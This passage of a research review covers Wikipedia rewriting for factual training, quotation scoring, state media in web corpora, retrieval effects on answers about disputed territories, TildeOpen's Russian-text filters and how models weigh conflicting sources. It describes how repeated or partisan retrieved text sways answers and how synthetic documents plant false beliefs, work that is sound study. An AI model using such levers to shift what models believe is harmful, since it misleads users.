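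Lin and colleagues checked whether the weaker methods did worse because their texts left out the answers. For a sample of 100 questions, the generated question-and-answer pairs covered slightly more of the answers than Active Reading's texts did. But Active Reading's texts about an article were more varied. The researchers suggest that this variety helps a model learn, but they did not test its effect separately.

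Accuracy on the test questions fell sharply when the researchers added other articles to make the collection 16 times larger, though still under 2% of Wikipedia. They restored it by making each update to the weights much larger and mixing in a lot of ordinary pretraining text. It is still unclear why the ordinary text helps a model learn facts from other documents.

WikiExpert is Llama 3.1 8B trained further on a trillion tokens generated from 6 million Wikipedia articles, mixed with a trillion tokens of ordinary text. Training covered the whole mixture four times, or 8 trillion tokens in all. The model's score on the full SimpleQA set rose from 7.3% to 23.5%, above the 17.1% of Llama 3.1 405B, which is about 50 times larger. The gains on more common facts were small, from 29.0% to 31.2% on Natural Questions and from 64.3% to 68.5% on TriviaQA, and the 405B model stayed far ahead on both.

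Nobody trained a matching model on 8 trillion tokens with ordinary Wikipedia text in place of the rewritten text, so the evidence that the form of the text mattered comes from the smaller test. Wikipedia was also the source of half of WikiExpert's extra training text, compared with less than 0.1% of OLMo 2's pretraining data.

### Rewriting methods from 2026

Two papers from the Chinese company Tencent compare ways of rewriting Wikipedia, and both use Olmo 3 models taken from before mid-training. In *WRAP++*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write questions that require facts from two linked articles. One pair was the articles on the film composers Hans Zimmer and Ludwig Göransson. Göransson replaced Zimmer on one film when Zimmer left to score another.

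They measured how often at least one of 128 attempts at a SimpleQA question was correct. For the 7-billion-weight model, training on about 8 billion tokens of ordinary Wikipedia text raised this from 34.8% to 39.2%. Training on the same amount of questions about two linked articles raised it to 45.1%. Placing the two articles before each question during training lowered the result to 38.9%, probably because the model could copy the answer instead of recalling it. The links between articles mattered less, since training on questions about randomly paired articles still gave 43.5%.

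Counting the best of 128 attempts is generous, since Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *AFCS* that the same starting model answered only 3.6% of SimpleQA questions correctly in a single attempt. Their method first extracts 313 million facts from English Wikipedia. A language model then writes summaries, paraphrases, continuations and questions around chosen facts, so it cannot skip them, whereas a model given a whole passage to rewrite tends to leave out table rows, minor characters and exact dates. In a check of the generated text, this method covered 85% of the facts sampled, compared with 73% and 77% for two methods that rewrite passages.

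After training on 20 billion tokens of this text, the 7-billion-weight model's score on PopQA rose from 23.1% to 29.8%. The two passage-rewriting methods reached 25.7% and 26.4%. Accuracy on obscure subjects, those with fewer than 100 page views a month, rose from 25.1% to 38.2%, while accuracy on subjects with more than 10,000 slipped from 50.6% to 49.9%. The model had presumably already learned about popular subjects from the rest of the web.

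Coverage seemed to matter in this experiment but not in Lin and colleagues', perhaps because Wang and colleagues generated much less text relative to the original. English Wikipedia has about 8.4 billion tokens, so WikiExpert's training data contained roughly 120 generated tokens for every original one, while Wang and colleagues generated little more than two. With so few restatements, a fact that the rewriting model skips may not appear at all.

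The best form of rewriting may also depend on the source. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) compared methods on the documents from a reading-comprehension test instead of Wikipedia. It reports that generated questions and answers taught an 8-billion-weight model more per token than Active Reading did, and that the gains from existing methods levelled off as the amount of text grew.

A small amount of rewritten text can improve a model's scores. Wang and colleagues replaced 5 billion of the 100 billion tokens in an Olmo 3 mid-training mix with their rewritten text. After mid-training, the model scored 26.1% on PopQA, compared with 23.2% for the usual mix, and the average over 12 general tests rose by about one point.

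Rewriting strengthens a source's facts but replaces its wording, so a word-for-word search may not trace them back to Wikipedia.

### Measuring quotation with the QUIP-Score

Other researchers have tried to make models use Wikipedia's own words, so that readers can check an answer more easily. Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023), in *According to*, introduced the QUIP-Score to measure this:

QUIP-Score = 25-character sequences in the answer that occur in the corpus / all 25-character sequences in the answer

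Spaces and punctuation count as characters, and the sequences overlap, so a 39-character answer has 15 sequences. Suppose the corpus contains only the sentence "Lake Baikal, in Siberia, has a maximum depth of 1,642 metres."

| Answer | Sequences found | QUIP-Score |
|---|---|---|
| It has a maximum depth of 1,642 metres. | 13 of 15 | 87% |
| It has a maximum depth of 1,462 metres. | 2 of 15 | 13% |
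| It is 1,642 metres deep at its deepest point. | 0 of 21 | 0% |

The third answer is correct but scores zero because it paraphrases. The first answer would still score 87% if the question were about Lake Superior, even though it would then be wrong.

In practice the corpus is all of Wikipedia, and 25 characters is only about five words, so many sequences match by chance. Weller and colleagues found that Wikipedia articles scored 99.9% and random documents from the Pile scored 17%, so a score of 35% indicates much less quotation than it appears to. They also checked 200 model outputs by hand. About 20% of those with scores below 25% contained invented information, compared with 6% of those above 75%. This correlation doesn't show that quoting reduces invention, since models may quote most on popular subjects, where they are also most accurate.

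### Asking a model to quote

The simplest way to get a model to quote more is to ask it to. Weller and colleagues added an instruction to each question, had the model answer with a short explanation, and scored the response. The table shows ChatGPT's results on Natural Questions.

| Added instruction | QUIP-Score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8% | 32.9% |
| Use only information attributable to Wikipedia | 37.0% | 33.9% |
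| Use information from Reddit | 26.5% | 31.6% |
| Use no information from Wikipedia | 32.0% | 32.0% |

Naming Wikipedia in the instruction increased quotation slightly and hardly changed accuracy, which fell from 77.8% to 76.6% on TriviaQA. Forbidding Wikipedia had almost no effect on quotation, which suggests that the model could not identify which of its knowledge came from Wikipedia. The instruction to use Reddit may have reduced quotation more because it changed the style of the answer. Similarly, part of the increase with the Wikipedia instruction may come from stock encyclopedia phrases.

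Small models did not quote more when asked to, and some quoted less. The instruction also worked with other sources. When ChatGPT answered questions about tax cases, an instruction naming the US tax code raised the overlap between its answers and the code's text from 4.4% to 13.3%, and accuracy rose from 52% to 55%.

### Training a model to quote

Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable by Design*, got much larger increases through preference training. They had Llama 2 7B Chat write several answers to each of 20,000 questions and calculated each answer's QUIP-Score against Wikipedia. They then paired answers with similar lengths but different scores and, without using human ratings, trained the model to prefer the one that quoted more.

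On new questions from Natural Questions, training raised the average QUIP-Score from 34.9% to 54.5%. With the original model, asking for information from Wikipedia raised the score only to 36.2%, and picking the highest-scoring of 32 answers gave 50.4%. The training also raised the score on questions from a Reddit forum, from 26.8% to 41.4%. A base version of Llama 2, trained in the same way to continue Wikipedia passages, went from 25.7% to 59.2%.

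In one example, training the model to quote Wikipedia corrected a wrong answer. When asked which basketball player had won the most NBA Most Valuable Player awards, the original model named LeBron James without saying how many he had won, and credited two other players with five each. After the training, it correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, in words that largely matched Wikipedia.

The evidence on general accuracy is less direct. On Natural Questions, Zhang and colleagues measured how closely answers resembled reference passages from Wikipedia, and quoting Wikipedia would increase that resemblance even if the answers were no more accurate. On the Reddit questions, whose reference answers came from Reddit users, the resemblance fell slightly. Better evidence comes from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where the share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose from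 46.6% to 51.5%. The model also declined to answer slightly more often, and its scores on four general tests fell by 0.7 to 1.6 points.

The QUIP-Score does not distinguish one long quotation from many short ones, so the training may have rewarded scattered phrases that are of little use to a reader checking a claim. The method also does not identify which article a phrase came from.

### When post-training hides a source

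In the question-answering experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained the model only on its own answers, not on Wikipedia articles. The additional quotations must therefore have come mostly from text the model had already memorised. Its earlier post-training had done little to make it quote that text.

Post-training can also hide memorised text without removing it. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning can restore a model's recall of books after post-training has suppressed it.

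This makes a finished chatbot's answers weak evidence about what its weights contain. A chatbot that never quotes a newspaper may still have memorised some of the newspaper's articles and may repeat their facts in different words. A developer who wants to keep a source out of the weights would have to exclude both the source and its copies on other websites from training.

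## Retrieval from Wikipedia and from state media on disputed territories

A chatbot can retrieve a source even if that source was kept out of the model's weights. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, published in October 2026, examines state media (news outlets that a government owns, runs or heavily influences) in both training data and retrieval. The researchers counted state media pages in web corpora used for pretraining. They then gave articles from those outlets to four models and asked them which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to.

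### State media in web corpora

The researchers took their list of outlets from State Media Monitor, a database that rates each outlet's funding, ownership and editorial control. They sorted the outlets into "controlled", such as Russia's RT and China's Xinhua, and "independent", such as the BBC. They then extracted every page on those outlets' websites from FineWeb, which covers English-language crawls from 2013 to 2025, and from its multilingual counterpart, FineWeb-2. The resulting dataset, WorldStateMedia, has 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages. About half are duplicates of pages that Common Crawl collected more than once.

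State media supply only 0.2% to 0.6% of the English pages, depending on the crawl. Their share is much higher in some languages with little text online.

| Language | State media's share of pages | Controlled outlets' share of those |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% |
| Turkish | 3.4% | 91.4% |
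| Hungarian | 3.1% | 99.8% |
| Russian | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 0.2% | 74.8% |

Some outlets have no rating, so the remaining pages are not all from independent outlets. FineWeb-2 has only 166,000 Uyghur pages, so about 30,000 state media pages make up 17.8% of them. Russian has around 7 million state media pages, but they are a small part of a very large Russian web. The Uyghur figure also covers every government's outlets. The United States funds Radio Free Asia, which has published in Uyghur, so the state media pages may not all reflect Beijing's view.

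These figures cover only pages on the outlets' own sites, so they exclude the kind of state text that Waight and colleagues found elsewhere on the Chinese web.

### How crawler blocks changed the mix

Controlled outlets supplied 39% of the English state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Their share jumped from 36% to 60% in autumn 2016, as the number of controlled pages more than doubled. It then stayed mostly between 60% and 70% until the end of 2023, reached 81% in early 2024 and passed 90% in 2025. During this second rise, the number of independent pages fell several-fold, while the number of controlled pages changed much less. The researchers infer from the page counts that independent publishers had begun to block web crawlers, and the counts fit that explanation well.

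Measured against all English pages, the change looks quite different.

| Share of all English pages | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled outlets | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| Independent outlets | 0.22% | 0.01% |

The share from controlled outlets hardly grew, while the share from independent outlets fell to about a twentieth of what it was. The 93% figure therefore mostly reflects the absence of public broadcasters' pages rather than an increase in propaganda. Developers who rely on Common Crawl will have far fewer of the broadcasters' recent pages to train on, unless they obtain them elsewhere, for example through licensing.

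The exact percentages depend on the year of the ratings. The researchers applied the 2025 ratings to every year, although an outlet's independence can change. State Media Monitor moved the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, from independent to controlled in 2025, so all of its older articles count as controlled too. This matters because the United States supplies more English state media pages than any other country. With the 2022 ratings, the controlled share still rises from 33% to 82%.

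### Asking which country a territory belongs to

The territory questions come from BorderLines. *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (Li, Haider and Callison-Burch, 2023) introduced this test, which is based on English Wikipedia's list of territorial disputes. One question asks whether Ceuta, a city on the North African coast, is a territory of Spain or Morocco. The model receives each question in English and in the main language of each claimant, which makes 720 questions in the version used here. It has to choose one of the claimants, so it cannot answer that the territory is disputed.

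The reference answer is the country that controls the territory according to Wikipedia, which for Ceuta is Spain. If a model answers "Spain" in English and Spanish but "Morocco" in Arabic, only its Arabic answer differs from the reference.

| Score | What it measures | Result for Ceuta |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Whether the English answer matches the reference | 100% |
| Consistency | Share of pairs of answers that match each other | 1 pair of 3, or 33% |
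| Geopolitical bias | (C − N) / N | Undefined |

C is how often the model's answers match the reference in the controlling country's language, and N is the average rate in the other claimants' languages. For Ceuta, C is 100% and N is 0%, so the formula divides by zero. The researchers therefore average C and N over many territories first. Without documents, GPT-4o matched the reference 77.4% of the time in the controlling country's language and 67.7% in the others, so its bias was (77.4 − 67.7) / 67.7, or 14.3%. A bias of zero means the two rates are equal.

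Only 161 of the 251 territories have a single known controller. The other 90 count towards consistency but have no reference answer.

Even without retrieved documents, instructions in the prompt could easily sway a model's answers. Li, Haider and Callison-Burch found that GPT-4's bias fell from 21.6% to 10.2% when they told it to answer as a UN peacekeeper, and rose to 33.8% when they told it to answer as a citizen of the country whose language they were using.

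### Retrieval from Wikipedia

In *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2024) added Wikipedia passages to the test. For each question, a search system chose the ten passages closest to it in meaning, either from Wikipedia in the question's language alone or from Wikipedia in English and all the claimants' languages.

Both kinds of retrieval reduced geopolitical bias in the four models the study focused on. The largest effects were on Command-R, which the company Cohere trained specifically to use retrieved documents. With passages in the question's language, its bias fell from 28.7% to 12.2% and its consistency rose from 64.2% to 74.3%. With passages in several languages, its bias was 5.9% and its consistency was 78.7%. GPT-4o's consistency fell slightly, from 79.9% to 77.2%, when all its passages were in the question's language.

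To test how much the passages mattered, the researchers also gave models passages in a language other than the question's, such as Arabic passages with a Spanish question about Ceuta. The bias of Llama 3 8B fell from 25.4% without documents to −9.0% with these passages, meaning that its answers now matched the reference less often in the controlling country's language than in the others. Despite Wikipedia's neutrality policy, its language editions evidently differ enough to reverse the pattern in a model's answers.

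On Crimea, which Russia annexed from Ukraine in 2014, GPT-4o mini favoured Russia when it answered without documents and Ukraine when it had them. Most of the passages that expressed a view supported Ukraine. On the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, GPT-4o was given the same neutral English passage with questions in several languages. It used the passage to justify choosing Vietnam when the question was in Vietnamese and China when it was in simplified Chinese.

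### Retrieval from state media

WorldStateMedia made it possible to repeat the test with sources that openly take sides. In English, Russian state media wrote that Crimea "rejoined Russia", while Ukrainian state media wrote that Russia had "annexed" it.

The researchers took articles either from a country's English-language state media, aimed at foreigners, or from its media in other languages, aimed mainly at its own people. They gave the model either articles from the country whose language the question was in or articles from a pool of all the claimants' media. Testing each combination with four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Command-R and Llama 3.1 8B) gave 16 settings, compared with eight for Wikipedia. The table shows how each kind of retrieval changed agreement with the reference answers, relative to giving the model no documents.

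| Documents | Agreement rose | Little or no change | Agreement fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| State media | 2 | 6 | 8 |

A country's English-language media changed the answers most. When models read only English articles from the country whose language the question was in, bias rose above 100% for Llama and Command-R, meaning that they matched the reference more than twice as often in the controlling country's language as in the other claimants' languages. Articles aimed at domestic readers had a smaller effect. The researchers suggest that governments may write more polemically for foreigners, or that models may adopt a view more readily when they read it in English, but the experiment does not separate these explanations.

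Pooling all the claimants' media made every model's answers less biased and more consistent across languages, for both kinds of media. But it also produced the lowest agreement with the reference answers, which were based on Wikipedia.

Answers probably became more consistent partly because questions in every language drew on one pool, so the model was likely to receive similar articles each time. The Wikipedia experiment fits this explanation, since GPT-4o was most consistent when all its passages were in English. A shared pool may also be unbalanced. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 215,984 English articles from controlled Russian outlets and only 4,066 from Ukrainian ones, so a search for the closest matches may return mostly Russian articles.

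Another approach is to have the model weigh the opposing claims. *Improving Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Language Models through Dialectic Reasoning Argumentations* (2025) tested this on BorderLines. Compared with ordinary retrieval, the approach raised GPT-4o's score by 15% on one measure of agreement and 19.6% on another.

### Problems with the comparison

The test favours Wikipedia because the reference answers come from Wikipedia, so a model that retrieves Wikipedia articles is partly looking up the expected answers. The fall in agreement with the reference answers when the model retrieves state media is harder to dismiss, because the baseline is the same model without retrieval. Even so, it shows that the state media articles moved answers away from Wikipedia's account, which doesn't necessarily mean the answers became less accurate.

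The reference records who controls a territory, not who has the better legal claim. A model can therefore score lower for following international recognition and higher for reflecting the controlling country's propaganda. By contrast, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* notes that Wikidata lists Cape Plaka, in Crimea, under Ukraine, although Russia has occupied it since 2014.

The Wikipedia search covered only articles about the territory and its claimants, whereas the state media search covered the whole news collection and so had many more chances to return an only loosely related article.

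Some countries publish very little state media in English. Britain and Argentina both claim the Falkland Islands, but WorldStateMedia has 6.35 million English pages from Britain and only 124 from Argentina. A question asked in Spanish about the islands could therefore draw on at most 124 English pages from Argentina. It is unclear how much such small collections contributed to the large effect of English-language media.

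The experiment used both controlled and independent outlets, so it cannot show whether editorial control makes a difference. It also didn't compare them with private newspapers, which may take their own country's side too. Chatbots don't usually have to name one owner. A user asking about Crimea would probably read an explanation of both claims, and the articles might change its emphasis without changing its conclusion.

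### Evidence from newer models

All four models date from 2024, and the researchers left tests of newer ones to later work. More capable models may be better at recognising a partisan source, but they may also follow their documents more closely. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) argues that the more faithfully a model follows retrieved material, the more likely its answer is to reproduce that material's mix of stances. The results for Command-R support this, since it was the model trained for retrieval, and Wikipedia passages changed its answers most.

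The language of a question still affects the answers of newer models tested without documents. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) put ten questions about Taiwan's sovereignty to 17 models in Chinese and English. Fifteen took different stances in the two languages. GPT-5.2 and the older GPT-4o mini had perfect scores in both, so age alone does not explain the difference between models.

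A larger test, *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026), asked GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 112 languages how far they agreed with ten pairs of statements about the war in Ukraine. Each pair had one pro-Russian and one pro-Ukrainian statement, and two of the pairs were about Crimea. The score for each language is average agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones, on a scale from −100 to 100.

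The models leaned towards Ukraine in every language. The average score was −70 in Ukrainian, −45 in Russian, −43 in Mandarin and, closest to zero, −27 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. Countries whose languages produced scores closer to zero tended to have more favourable public opinion of Russia and to give less aid to Ukraine.

Chupilkin suggests that wartime propaganda in training data could explain the pattern, and cites the finding that continued pretraining on Chinese state news changes a model's answers. But he did not trace any narrative through the training data. Poor language ability could also explain the results for languages such as Sango, because a model that understands a language poorly may give similar ratings to opposing statements, which would move its score towards zero regardless of its training data about the war. The statements were also translated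 automatically, and nobody independently confirmed that they meant the same thing in every language. Neither problem easily explains the gap between Ukrainian and Russian, which all three companies' models presumably handle well.

### Filtering Russian text for TildeOpen

Tilde, a Latvian language technology company, tried to keep Russian propaganda out of the training data for TildeOpen, a model with 30 billion weights trained on text in 34 European languages. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) describe the two filters used for this in *TildeOpen LLM*, and believe they were the first to use such an approach in training a language model.

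The first filter removed whole websites, whatever their language. It blocked Russian outlets under EU sanctions, sites that Latvia's media regulator had restricted, and the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian sites. The second filter applied only to Russian documents. A program sorted those that remained into 200 topics by which words tended to occur together, and the team discarded topics whose keywords related to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents. Russian still supplied 77.5 billion of the two trillion training tokens, more than any other human language except English, German, French and Polish.

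Bergmanis and colleagues describe the website bans as a legal obligation rather than an editorial choice. The EU sanctions prohibit broadcasting and distributing the outlets' content, but it is less clear that they prohibit training a model on it.

They justify the topic filter by citing Russian law, which restricts speech about LGBT rights and can punish public opposition to the war in Ukraine with up to 15 years in prison. Russian web pages on these subjects are therefore likely to express the state's view, whereas writers in the other languages can disagree with each other. On this argument, leaving the Russian text alone would not be neutral, because the Russian state has already filtered it.

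That is a good reason to distrust the text, but a weaker reason to delete it by subject. A topic filter removes an exiled journalist's report on the invasion along with defences of it, and a gay Russian's account of their own life along with hate speech. The model must then learn about these subjects mostly from text in other languages, whose writers have their own views of Russia and its history. The developer has replaced one slant with another, even if the new one allows more disagreement. Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may have removed social and cultural nuance, for example from forums.

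The filter also treats Russian as a special case, which is harder to defend given the findings in WorldStateMedia. State media supply a larger share of web pages in Serbian, Hungarian and Turkish than in Russian, and nearly all of those pages come from controlled outlets. Tilde trained TildeOpen on all three languages without a similar topic filter. Tilde could reply that it is concerned about criminal censorship and organised propaganda, not the number of state media pages, but choosing which governments to guard against is still a political decision.

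Banning named websites is easier to defend than removing a topic, because outsiders can inspect and challenge the list, and other Russian writing on the same subjects remains. It is probably less effective, since state text spreads to so many unofficial sites. A compromise would be to remove the topic but keep exiled and independent Russian outlets, or to give those outlets extra weight.

There is no evidence yet on whether the filters worked. Bergmanis and colleagues could not afford to train a second model without them, and they have not tested TildeOpen for political bias. They warn that it may still produce Russian propaganda. The filters also apply only to training data, so a chatbot built on TildeOpen could retrieve an article from an excluded site unless its operator also blocked that site from retrieval.

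## Which sources models believe when documents disagree

A chatbot that searches the web will sometimes retrieve two documents that contradict each other. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested whether the stated source of each document affects the answer. It used invented facts and sources because a model may already have learned a real fact or a real newspaper's reputation, which would make the effect hard to measure.

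### Invented facts from invented sources

The facts came from an existing collection of fictional people, places, organisations, products and events, each with attributes such as a nationality or a budget. For 373 of them, the researchers created plausible alternative values, which gave 7,440 pairs of descriptions that differ in a single detail. They also invented sources of four types: government agencies (such as the civil registry of an invented place), newspapers, social media users (such as @GrantedMortal7505) and named individuals.

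Each prompt showed the two descriptions as tables and asked about the disputed detail, with the two values as options A and B. The researchers ran the prompts on 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 3 to 72 billion weights. They recorded the probabilities of the tokens "A" and "B", first without sources and then with them. The preference score is the difference:

preference for A's source = P(A, with sources) − P(A, without sources)

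In a made-up example, a civil registry gives a composer's birth year as 1961 (option A) and a social media user gives it as 1964 (option B). Without sources, the model gives "A" a probability of 0.44 and "B" 0.36, and other tokens share the rest. A's share of their combined probability is 0.44 / 0.80 = 0.55. With sources, the probabilities are 0.63 and 0.27, so A's share is 0.70. The score is 0.70 − 0.55 = 0.15, or 15 percentage points in favour of the registry.

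The subtraction matters because this model already leaned towards A, perhaps only because that table came first. The researchers also ran every pair in both orders and averaged the scores.

### The ranking, and how repetition reverses it

Every model favoured a table with a source over one marked as having none. Overall, the models ranked government agencies above newspapers, and both above individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. Models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers, but a person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

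The prompts gave no way to tell which value was right. But when the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", eight of the models gave it a probability of at most about 12% on average.

Repeating a claim could reverse the ranking. The researchers paired a government agency's claim with a conflicting claim from social media users, and presented the users' claim in three ways. The table shows the average change in the preference score for each.

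| Social media side of the prompt | Average shift | Side the models then favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with a copy of the table | 33.9 points | Social media |
| One user, with the same table twice | 30.0 points | Social media |
| Two users named above a single table | 6.2 points | Government |

One user repeating a claim swayed the models almost as much as two users agreeing on it, while a second user who added no text had very little effect. The models were evidently responding to the amount of text rather than the number of people behind it. This could matter a great deal for retrieval, because the web is full of copies. If a search returns three sites that carry the same scripted Chinese news article and one that disputes it, the model may believe the article.

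Removing duplicates before the model receives them would help with exact copies, but two independent reports of the same fact can also look alike. Telling the model to consider credibility and ignore repetition weakened the effect of repetition, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking of sources.

Schuster and colleagues had more success with fine-tuning. They trained Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, on pairs of prompts that were identical except that one repeated a table. Training minimised

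loss = 0.2 × D(without repetition) + 0.8 × D(with repetition)

D measures how far the new model's probabilities for A and B are from the original model's probabilities without repetition. The first term preserves the original preferences, and the second trains the model to answer as if the repeated table had appeared only once.

The researchers fine-tuned the model with newspapers and named individuals as sources, then tested it on government agencies and social media users with a prompt about credibility added. When a claim with no source appeared twice against a government agency's claim, the shift caused by repetition fell by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55. When a social media user repeated the claim, the shift fell by 78.3%, to 7.2 points. The model's preference for the government over social media was then 9.1 points, so on average it still slightly favored the government's claim.

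These results come from one small model, and all the experiments used tables and required the model to answer without reasoning first. The sources included no encyclopedias, so the study doesn't show where Wikipedia would rank.

It is also unclear whether the ranking is a good one. A civil registry is a sensible authority on birth dates, but a defence ministry may be unreliable about its own war. People do not always rank a newspaper above an individual. Schuster and colleagues cite a 1951 experiment in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*.

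### Reliable and unreliable news sites

A model that favours newspapers over social media may still fail to distinguish good newspapers from bad ones. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues tested this in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026), using 132 real news sites with reliability scores that combined several existing sets of ratings. They asked 13 models, including GPT-5, questions with numerical answers, such as what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973. They then told each model that a particular site had given a figure, and asked again. The figure was the true answer multiplied by a third, a half, one, two or three.

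A site's reliability had little to do with how much models changed their answers after reading it. The rank correlation between reliability and the size of the change was only 0.03, and the correlation for popularity was 0.07. When two sites made the same claim, the more reliable one produced the larger change 51% to 52% of the time, barely above chance. Larger and newer models did no better on these measures.

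The models had some relevant knowledge. When the researchers asked them to rate each site before answering, their ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the published scores. Their changes of answer correlated moderately with their own ratings, at 0.46. A chatbot's operator could therefore benefit somewhat from asking for a rating first, but the changes of answer still had a correlation of only 0.09 with the sites' actual reliability.

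These results are compatible with the ranking in *Whose Facts Win?*, since a model can respond to the type of source and to signs of popularity without responding to an outlet's record. The tasks also differed in that Schuster and colleagues put two sources side by side, which makes the contrast obvious, whereas Ashkinaze and colleagues presented one claim at a time.

Even when one source is obviously more reliable, a model may still draw on the other if its answer has to be longer than a single letter. *The SMeL Test* (2025) had models summarise two documents, one from a reliable source and one from Reddit, with instructions to ignore the unreliable one. When the reliable source was Wikipedia, the Reddit text still influenced 67% to 73% of the summaries by four models from OpenAI and Google, according to a model that graded them.

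*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that false claims changed answers far more often when the prompt attributed them to a credible outside source than when they came from the user. Claims presented as the official output of a lookup tool were especially influential. Search results typically reach a chatbot through a tool, so the model might give a fringe website's claim more weight because a search returned it.

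### Learning which source is reliable

Schuster and colleagues think models absorb people's ideas about credibility from training text. All 13 models they studied had been post-trained, so the study cannot separate the effects of post-training from those of pretraining. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that models' preferences for certain sources sometimes completely overrode the content, but did not determine what caused those preferences. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports that models that process both images and text have stored impressions of how credible eight news outlets are, and that these impressions partly match a professional rating.

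A model could learn such preferences from text that describes a source as trustworthy. It could also learn them from the source's record, if statements labeled with that source agree with the rest of the training data more often than statements labeled with another. Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, tested the second possibility on the largest GPT-3 model.

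The researchers fine-tuned the model on descriptions of 60 invented chatbots. Two invented news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, described each chatbot differently. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included descriptions with no source, which agreed with one of the two. The researchers varied how often these descriptions agreed with TechNews. They then asked about the other 20 chatbots, for which nothing in the data settled the disagreement.

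| Chatbots on which TechNews was right in training | Answers matching TechNews on the other chatbots |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

When TechNews was right 75% of the time, the model followed it on 92% of the new chatbots. It mostly followed the more accurate source instead of dividing its answers in proportion to how often each source had been right. The 60% in the last row should ideally be 50%. The difference may be due to chance, or the model may have favored TechNews because its name was a better fit for news about chatbots.

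The test only required the model to recall a description. The researchers also tried to make the model behave like the chatbot that the more reliable source described, but the early results were inconclusive.

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) describes a closely related experiment that used random strings as source labels, so the labels themselves gave no hint of which source was reliable. A Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights first trained on statements linking aliases to famous people, such as "xyz" to Cleopatra, and on questions and answers about the aliases. The statements always matched the answers when they carried one label and never did when they carried the other.

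In a second stage, the model trained only on new statements, all true, each with one of the two labels. Afterwards it answered questions about the new aliases better if the statement had carried the reliable label, even though nothing in the second stage rewarded learning more from those statements. The effect was small but consistent over 20 runs. It first became noticeable in models with a billion weights and grew with model size. In a more direct test, the model learned statements with a label it had never seen even better than those with the reliable label, a result that remains unexplained.

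A later test on a much larger model found little sign of such trust. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents for each of several false claims, such as that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). They rewrote the documents to cite well-known people and institutions, believable fictional ones or none. The choice of source made no strong difference to whether the model adopted the claim. Stating the claim directly and keeping the documents consistent mattered much more.

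This is consistent with the earlier experiments, where the labels were useful because the sources disagreed and one had a better record. All 40,000 baking documents agreed, so the model had little reason to distinguish between them. The result suggests that attaching a respected name to a claim adds little when thousands of documents already repeat it.

### Training with each page's web address

Most pretraining text has no source label beyond what the page itself mentions. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, MeCo, that puts the site's address, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90% of training. The loss counts only the document's own tokens, so the model can use the address but doesn't have to predict it. The last 10% of training uses documents without addresses. Without that final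 stage, the model's scores fell sharply when the prompt had no address.

A model with 1.6 billion weights trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 on ten standard tests, compared with 55.7 for an ordinary model trained on the same number of tokens. The ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score, so training with the addresses cut the data needed by a third. Each result comes from a single run, but the method also helped with other corpora and with models of 600 million to 8 billion weights.

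Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, found a larger reduction in training data with a different procedure. They put full page addresses before 90% of the text and mixed in the unlabelled 10% throughout training. After 60 billion tokens, their model matched an ordinary one trained on 100 billion, but only on tests that showed five solved examples before each question. Without examples, the addresses made almost no difference. The researchers also tried MeCo and found no improvement, possibly because they used different data and tests.

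The addresses do not need to be meaningful. When Gao and colleagues replaced each page's address with a random string shared by all pages on the same site, the average score was again 56.7. Short topic labels, such as "technology leader biography", gave 56.6, and keeping only the ending of the address, such as "org", gave 56.2.

Gao and colleagues suggest two explanations for the labels' effect and do not choose between them. The labels may only sort documents into groups, without teaching the model anything about trust. Or the model may learn that pages marked with a certain string are full of facts that help it predict other pages, and so learn more from them. A model can learn to treat even a random string as a sign of reliability, as one did in the experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment with junk biographies also supports the second explanation, because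 a meaningless token was enough to help a model store the useful biographies.

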